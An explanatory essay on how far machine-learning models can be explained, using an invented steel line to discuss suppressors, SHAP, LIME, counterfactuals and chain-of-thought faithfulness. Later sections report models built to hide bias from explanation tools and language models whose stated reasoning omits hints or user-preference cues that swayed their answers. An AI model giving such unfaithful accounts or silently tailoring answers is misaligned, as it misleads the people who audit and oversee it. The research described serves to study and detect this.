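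The same problem occurs beyond plain regression. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for popular explanation methods and showed that most of them give a suppressor some importance. Tests that remove or scramble an input and measure the loss of accuracy also give a suppressor importance, because the predictions get worse without sensor *b*. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to generalised additive models, which replace each fixed coefficient with a curve. In hospital records, Clark and colleagues found that a model of patient deaths used inputs that were uninformative about mortality on their own.

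Suppressors also complicate checks for discrimination. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a model that includes race or sex only to remove their influence on predictions of reoffending. An auditor who looked only at the coefficient for sex might reject a model that was correcting for a bias in another input. A zero coefficient doesn't prove that the model is fair either, because other inputs can act as proxies for sex.

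The weight on sensor *b* still correctly gives the change in the prediction when *b* rises by one and *a* stays the same, but it is a bad guide to which sensors carry information about hardness.

### Linear, but too long to follow

The invented regression has three inputs, and a supervisor can work it out in about two minutes. If the engineers used 20 readings and added the square of each one and the product of every pair, the formula would have 20 + 20 + 190 = 230 terms. It would still be a linear regression, because each term has a fixed coefficient, but at the same pace the supervisor would need about two and a half hours to calculate it. With 300 readings, the formula would include 44,850 pairs.

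The products, which statisticians call interactions, also change what a coefficient means. Suppose the engineers add this term to the original regression:

−0.02 × (transfer time − 10) × (oil temperature − 60)

An extra second of transfer still subtracts 0.30 points when the oil is at 60 °C, but it subtracts 0.80 points at 85 °C. Nobody can state the effect of a slow transfer any more without giving the oil temperature.

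Engineered features, which analysts calculate from the raw readings, also make a linear regression harder to explain. An input such as "logarithm of the variation in furnace temperature over the past ten minutes" may predict hardness well. But a supervisor can't picture it or adjust it directly, so a slip that gives it as the reason for a hold isn't much use.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can understand at most about seven rules at once. The limit may not be exactly seven, but a regression with 230 terms is far beyond it. A short decision tree would be easier to follow.

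### Do people notice a transparent model's mistakes?

Even a short regression with sensible coefficients may not help the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Some of them had a version with two inputs:

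price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants used a version of the model with eight inputs. About half of the people with each version saw the coefficients, and the rest saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments in the test, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

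The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After some practice, those with a model looked at twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best (p < 0.001). Those shown all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

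Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model's formula followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-input model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices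 divided by ten, produced similar results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Those who then saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who did not. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse (p < 0.001). With it, everyone's estimates improved and the groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

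The participants were lay people working with one regression on one task, and trained supervisors might do better. The experiments also contain a good argument for transparency. The researchers could design an apartment that the model would get wrong because they could see how much it added for each bathroom. Seeing the coefficients helped people who had time to look for faults, but not people working through a series of cases. On the invented line, the engineers should have the coefficients, while supervisors may gain more from a warning such as "transfer time outside the normal range".

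### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Many organisations use a complicated model and add post hoc explanations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, they should use an interpretable model from the start, such as a short list of rules, a scoring system with a few whole-number points, or an additive model.

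Rudin's central argument is that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is among the wrong ones. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. Rudin adds that a separate explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot.

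Much of the evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission and allow for it. However, COMPAS's documentation suggests that the model may not be very complicated and would be interpretable if the company published it, so in ISO/IEC's terms it may be more a closed box than an opaque one.

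*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that suppressors refute the notion that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin as a proponent of that notion. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. The formula *a* − *b* is a perfect explanation in that sense, and is misleading only when someone treats it as a description of the steel.

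### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

If interpretable models made many more mistakes, the case for them would be much weaker. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that advanced models can predict better but often at the expense of explainability, and that regulators may need to recognise trade-offs between the two. Rudin calls the necessity of such a trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, and gives three examples:

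- On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.
- In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes with explanations.
- In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those led to significant improvements.

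These examples come from the work of a committed advocate, and they predate the newest models for tabular data. More recent comparisons are mixed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, on 88,413 survey respondents. The additive model scored 0.8430. Two boosted tree ensembles scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables, scored 0.8440. Computing predictions for everyone took 0.1 seconds with the additive model and over 19 minutes with the foundation model.

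*TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. For the invented plant, with 10,000 batches a year, two points would mean 200 fewer wrong recommendations. But the comparison is with tree ensembles, so it doesn't directly measure how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable model. *TabTune* also says that boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems in a single domain. The heart survey fits that description, and a steel line probably does too.

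Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the trade-off misleading for another reason. They argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose, so an organisation that gives up accuracy for a simple model may not get the understanding it wanted. They accept that a model with few inputs leaves fewer inputs to investigate.

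The evidence supports trying an interpretable model first on tabular data, but it doesn't show that one will always be as accurate as a black box. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The invented plant could make this comparison in a few days, and it would learn more about its own trade-off between accuracy and interpretability than from anyone else's benchmark. The comparison is harder to set up for images or free text, where individual raw inputs have little meaning.

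### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also suggests that accurate interpretable models might be common, because a finite dataset usually doesn't determine a single best model. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some stated distance of the best. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to understand. Rudin presents this as a theory, and suspects that large Rashomon sets are common in practice but doesn't claim to have shown it.

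The three thermometer equations belong to one such set, and so might the plant's regression and its tree ensemble if the plant fitted both to the same data. Nearly all transfers take between 9 and 11 seconds, and within that range transfer time changes the regression's prediction by at most 0.3 points in either direction, so a model that leaves it out can be just as accurate. If a batch takes 25 seconds to reach the oil and every other reading is normal, the regression predicts 49.5 and recommends a hold, while the ensemble is unaffected by the delay and recommends a release.

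The past data can't settle which recommendation is better. The regression applies a coefficient estimated from transfers of about 10 seconds to one of 25 seconds, so it could be badly wrong about the size of the effect. A metallurgist would still prefer the regression, because slow cooling is known to leave steel soft. Rudin sees the freedom to choose between models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one that fits what they know.

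An explanation that rests on a single model is also weaker when equally accurate models can disagree. "The oil was too warm" may correctly explain why the ensemble held a batch, even though another model with the same accuracy would have released it. The plant can check how often this happens by refitting its regression on random samples of past batches. If the coefficient for an input keeps changing sign, supervisors shouldn't rely on it as a fact about the steel. If a batch's score moves back and forth across the cut-off of 50, the plant should note on the slip that the recommendation depends on which model it happened to choose.

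## How far can tree ensembles and neural networks be explained?

Nobody on the invented line could usefully work through the tree ensemble by hand, and a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, can need millions of multiplications for a single prediction. But anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and see how the output changes. Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations all work this way, so they apply to trees, neural networks and models whose internals are hidden. The methods are popular enough that a draft rule on medicines names LIME and SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values. But people use them to answer different questions, and the results of each depend on choices that the model doesn't determine.

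### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, they measure how much each input contributed to the gap between a given prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose the plant retrains its ensemble to predict the risk that a batch is soft, using only the oil temperature (A) and the furnace temperature (B). One batch had warm oil and a cool furnace.

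| Known inputs | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A only | 5% |
| B only | 4% |
| Both | 12% |

The model can't run with an input missing, so the software fills in values from past batches and averages the predictions. The 5% is the average prediction for this batch's oil temperature combined with the furnace temperatures of past batches.

If A is known first, it raises the risk from 2% to 5%, or 3 points. If B is already known, A raises the risk from 4% to 12%, or 8 points. The Shapley value of A is the average of the two, 5.5 points. B adds 2 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 4.5 points. The two values add up to 10 points, the full difference between 2% and 12%.

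Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for input j:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The factorials give the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets to evaluate, so KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets. TreeSHAP is faster on tree ensembles because it uses the structure of the trees.

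On its own, A adds 3 points and B adds 2. The other 5 appear only when warm oil and a cool furnace occur together. Shapley values split those 5 points equally. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model implies that half of the combined effect is due to the oil.

The method of filling in missing inputs matters even more. Suppose the engineers take the missing furnace temperatures only from past batches with similarly warm oil, many of which also had a cool furnace. The risk with A alone becomes 9%, and for simplicity the other three figures stay the same. A now adds 7 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. B adds 2 or 3, so its value is 2.5. The model and its 12% prediction haven't changed, but the oil now seems three times as important as the furnace, when before they were nearly equal.

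Both versions are defensible. The original treats the two temperatures as unrelated, while the new one also credits the oil temperature with the information it carries about the furnace. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme toy example. The data contain two groups of people, and changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moves almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

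### LIME

LIME answers the question "which simple formula behaves like the model around this case?" It works in four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the results and report its coefficients.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the aim as a formula. LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this total as small as possible:

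Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, f is the model under study, π(z) weights each copy by its closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses.

Someone has to decide how close the copies must be to the original, and that choice can make a feature look important or irrelevant. Suppose the ensemble predicts a risk of 4% with the oil below 79 °C and 12% above it, and a batch had oil at 80 °C. If all the copies lie within half a degree of 80 °C, the model returns 12% every time and oil temperature gets a coefficient of zero. With equally weighted copies at 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84 °C, the best-fitting line rises by 1.2 percentage points per degree.

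Because the copies are random, a second run can also give a different answer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's explanations of the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the model's decision. Under the plant's contract, supervisors were asked for an explanation of this kind. For batch 417, the smallest change that would have changed the ensemble's decision was oil at 77 °C instead of 85 °C. Formally, for inputs x, the method searches for the shortest change v for which the model's decision on x + v differs from its decision on x.

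"Shortest" again needs a definition. Suppose that either changing the oil temperature by 8 °C or making the furnace 20 °C hotter would have released batch 417. The oil change is smaller in degrees. But if the oil normally varies by 4 °C and the furnace by 15 °C, the oil change is twice the normal variation and the furnace change only 1.3 times, so the furnace change is shorter by that measure.

The number of possible counterfactuals grows with the number of inputs. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression, even when both models had made the same decision.

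A counterfactual can be checked against the model with a single rerun, unlike the explanations from the other two methods. A metallurgist would still have to judge whether cooler oil would have made the parts harder.

### When methods disagree

Many engineers run several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

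The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets and eight models. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. The gradient methods need access to the network's internals. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, so they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a picture, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

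In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses on how to resolve a conflict, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities. A conflict between them reveals little unless both use the same baseline and the same way of filling in inputs. The two versions of the steel example show why this is right, but it doesn't help practitioners much. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 already knew that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable, and they still expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most.

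Agreement between explanation methods is useful evidence that an explanation is right, though not proof. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on credit data and treats a pattern as less likely to be an artefact of one technique if all three find it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This avoids conflicting explanations, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

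### Hiding a biased model

Slack and colleagues tested whether someone could deliberately deceive LIME and SHAP. Using data on reoffending, violent crime and credit, they built models that based their decisions about real people entirely on race or sex, but were designed so that standard versions of both methods would produce innocuous explanations. In the test cases, the explanations did not flag race or sex as important.

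Comparing these models' decisions across groups would have revealed the discrimination immediately, because the models treated the groups as differently as possible. An auditor checking a model for discrimination should therefore compare its decisions on real cases before looking at any attribution chart.

Concealment is also possible with an ordinary model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that common data preparation choices, such as how to represent an input, can significantly change SHAP explanations. Someone could use these choices to hide the importance of a protected characteristic while barely changing the predictions, the paper also shows. An honest team could make the same choices for convenience and never notice their effect on the explanations.

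### What an attribution can't establish

The problems so far might seem fixable with better software and honest users. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of them aren't. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as 5.5 and 4.5 add up to 10.
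- *Linearity:* if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

Completeness can make attributions misleading even when a model has only one input. Suppose a model predicts risk from oil temperature, and its average prediction over past batches is 5%. If it also predicts 5% for a batch with oil at 74 °C, the temperature's attribution must be zero, because the prediction equals the average. Yet the model might predict 9% at 75 °C, so an engineer would be wrong to read the zero as meaning that oil temperature doesn't matter for this batch.

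The theorem generalises this to any moderately flexible family of models, such as neural networks. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, the family contains a model with both. An attribution alone therefore can't guarantee better than random guessing on whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output is sensitive to the input at all. The result doesn't apply to linear models.

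This describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied single inputs, recorded the network's output, and compared it with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the tests concerned small changes around each case. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

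In a paper last revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to decision trees and counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the model's behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone would allow. SHAP explanations fail even this modest test for decision trees of unlimited depth, no matter how many are collected, as long as the number is finite. They become informative if the recipient knows that the trees have limited depth. Knowing that a model is simple thus makes its explanations more useful, which fits Rudin's case for interpretable models.

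If a search finds the closest possible counterfactual, the recipient learns that no smaller change would alter the decision, however complex the model is. Practical software usually stops at a reasonably close one, which for a complex model reveals the decision at a single point and nothing about nearby points. The invented plant could find the closest one to the nearest degree and second, because its ensemble has only three inputs and a computer can try every combination at that precision, but a bank with 200 inputs can't do this.

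The test for information is not demanding. Günther and colleagues don't measure how much anyone learns from an explanation that passes it, and they limit their results to tabular data.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it without lying, because it can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even which of several equally accurate models to use. In one of their experiments, a linear regression and a random forest (another kind of tree ensemble) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ markedly even where the predictions matched.

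Suppose the company that maintains the furnace on the invented line also supplies the explanations, and the plant wants to know who should pay for a held batch. The company would rather report 2.5 points for the furnace than 4.5. It could defend that choice on technical grounds, and the plant would have no correct answer to check it against.

An outside examiner who can't run the model can't check whether the explanations reflect how it works. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run it should test it directly and ignore the explanations. This is convincing for a regulator with staff and computers, but it offers little to the refused customer, who usually can't run the model and has only the bank's explanation.

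Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what that customer could use instead. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the customer's chances. That is suspicious, but it only suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near this case, and the refusal itself may still be right. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision, and each has a counterpart on the steel line:

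- Equally good models disagree about the case. A refitted ensemble, just as accurate, would have released the batch.
- An input was wrong. The oil thermometer read 8 °C too high.
- Evidence that the model ignored overrules it. The laboratory measured the parts and found them hard enough.

None of these requires an explanation of the model, but they do require access to the recorded inputs, other models or further evidence, which the organisation may not want to give.

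### A factory where explanations helped

Explanations can still improve people's work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to check 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as a missing component. Every worker saw a quality score from an AI model. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking areas the model flagged as possible defects. The final sample was 48 workers, who averaged almost 14 years of experience.

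| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and defective boards, so nobody can do well on it by approving every board. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone, partly because they overruled it when it was right. Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the model on average and took no longer, at about five seconds per picture.

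Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with and without them found the same share of lesions, 90.4%. Those with heatmaps followed the model's correct predictions more often but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7%.

The factory result is strong evidence about this task, although 48 people is a small sample and 14% of the boards were defective, far more than inspectors normally see. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, by contrast, seeing a model's coefficients did not help people correct its mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that a heatmap points to a spot that an experienced worker can check at a glance, while a supervisor who reads "oil: 5.5 points" has nothing comparable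 to look at. If the component is there, the worker can dismiss the warning, even if the heatmap does not faithfully show how the model reached its score.

### Which uses survive

The negative results don't rule out using explanations to find faults. Suppose the ensemble also receives the number of the rack that carried each batch, and SHAP gives this number large attributions on many batches even though the racks are identical. An engineer can then rerun the model on 1,000 past batches with the rack numbers swapped. If 40 recommendations change, the model relies on the rack number, which should be irrelevant. The reruns prove this even if the attributions were inaccurate.

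An input can matter and still get an attribution of zero, so the plant should run the swap test on every input that must not affect the result, whatever its SHAP value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this kind of brute-force testing can come with guarantees. For ten inputs and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is practical for a small model, but the number of runs grows steeply with the number of inputs.

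Counterfactuals can still be used as statements about the model, provided that somebody has rerun the model to confirm them. Explanations that direct an expert's attention can also be used if the expert can check the object itself and a trial like the one at Siemens has shown that they improve the work. Günther and colleagues likewise accept explanations as a rule of thumb for debugging and exploring data.

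Attributions can't prove why a model made one particular decision. For the batch with a 12% risk, "5.5 points from the oil" and "7.5 points from the oil" are both correct calculations, and further study of the model wouldn't show which is the real reason. A clean attribution chart also can't show that a model doesn't discriminate, and a large attribution isn't grounds for telling a refused applicant to change that input. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. If the plant still wants Shapley values on its slips, it should print the rule for filling in missing inputs beside them, and settle that rule before any batch is held.

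## What can be explained about the output of a generative model?

On the invented steel line, reruns help to explain the tree ensemble. They are harder to interpret for the generative version, because a different output after a change could be due to the change or to chance. The generative version also writes reasons for its recommendation, and these read like an explanation whether or not they influenced the recommendation.

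### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ ÷ T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum covers all the candidates, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Suppose the invented model is about to write its recommendation and only two tokens are plausible, "hold" with a score of 2 and "release" with a score of 1. The probability of "hold" is 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. Each chosen token becomes part of the text, so one unusual draw can change everything that follows.

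At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, the output should then be the same every time. Engineers can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that every run uses the same draws. In practice, neither setting guarantees identical text.

### A thousand runs at temperature zero

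In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable parameters, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

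The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1,234 rounds to 1,230 and the second 4 is lost in the same way, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

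A server handles several users' requests in groups. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which the server adds numbers varies mainly because the number of requests in a group changes, not because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, as a common theory holds. Exactly the same group would produce exactly the same outputs, but a user can't control how busy the server is. When the researchers rewrote the software so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical.

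Making the output repeatable slowed the server. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a project that enforces repeatability only for requests that need it. This approach would suit a plant with a few dozen batches a day.

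The invented plant could probably replay its decisions if it ran the model itself and kept the same hardware and software, since a change in either can alter the results. It would have less control over an online service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. The outputs rarely diverged, and then only at a few token positions. Such differences hardly matter in a biography, but they would matter on the steel line if they affected the word "hold".

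### Repeatable but not understandable

Suppose the plant makes its model fully repeatable, and the model writes "Hold: transfer time over limit" for batch 417 on every run. A thousand copies of that sentence are no better evidence of what caused the recommendation than one. Conversely, anyone can understand a program that holds one batch in twenty at random for testing, even though its results can't be repeated without the seed.

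Fixing the random seed makes experiments easier, because any difference after an edit must come from the edit, but it can also make a trivial difference look important. If an operator's added comma lowers the probability of "hold" from 73% to 71%, and the fixed random draw lies between the two, the recommendation switches from hold to release. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies variation in the token probabilities, which could show an engineer that the comma barely mattered. If a supplier doesn't reveal the probabilities, the plant can estimate them from repeated runs with different seeds.

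### Asking the model why

The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's answer is to ask the model for one afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes what happened when researchers did this with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59. The researchers had traced the model's internal computation, which combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

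The addition method taught in school is a good justification for the model's answer, but the model didn't use it to produce that answer. A model learns to write explanations from text in which people explain things, so a fluent account of addition isn't evidence that the model added that way.

The plant can test such an account without looking inside the model. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors the model cited as decisive in a new prompt and checks whether the answer changes as the model's reasoning implies. For batch 417, engineers would replace the transfer time of 16 seconds with 10 seconds. Suppose the model recommends a hold in 93 of 100 runs before the change and in 91 of 100 after it. In that case, the sentence "transfer time over limit" describes a rule in the plant's procedure but does not explain the model's recommendation.

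A sharp drop in the number of holds would have shown that transfer time was a real influence, but not that the account was complete, since the model might also have responded to something the account left out.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It is more credible as a rationale than an explanation written afterwards, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the reasoning. However, the model can also reach the answer through a process that the text does not show.

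Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- *Causal relevance:* each step matters. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, that step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence:* the conclusion really follows from the written steps, and not from some hidden factor.
- *Completeness:* the text includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
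- *Soundness:* the steps are valid reasoning. The paper is less strict about this one, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

The reasoning a model writes out can omit part of how it reached its answer. For example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the correct length is 13. A few lines later, it uses 13 to calculate the perimeter and gets the right answer, without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would give a different perimeter, so some of the work must have happened outside them. A reader can detect this error from the text alone, but not a shortcut left out of a coherent explanation.

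How much the written reasoning affects the answer seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, and other research in which models kept writing long after the answer was fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to test whether they carry through to the answer, and also links the role of the reasoning to task difficulty. Comparing three readings with three limits is easy for a current model, so on the steel line the written reasoning may have little effect on the answer.

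Many researchers nevertheless treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and it identified 217 that relied on chains of thought to explain how a model works. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35.

### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers usually test completeness by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they start with questions the model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They then calculate:

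acknowledgment rate = (cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence) ÷ (cases where the model switched to the hinted wrong answer)

Because the model got these questions right without the hint, the hint is the likely cause of the switch.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a similar but larger test on 15 models with downloadable parameters. They wrote scenarios with two defensible sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a clue about which side the user would prefer. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails. It either summarized the preference plainly or gave raw material from which the model had to infer it. The test used 5,100 prompts, including controls.

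A separate model judged whether each answer took the preferred side, and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue. The researchers combined the two results:

silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning for 60% of those includes an acknowledgment of this, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without acknowledgment in the reasoning.

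Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on where the clue appeared and how plain it was. For all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The silent share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools. Some answers may have matched the preference by chance, although the researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue. A second judging model gave different absolute figures but the same main pattern.

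Earlier experiments, which Barez and colleagues summarise, also found large omissions in models' stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

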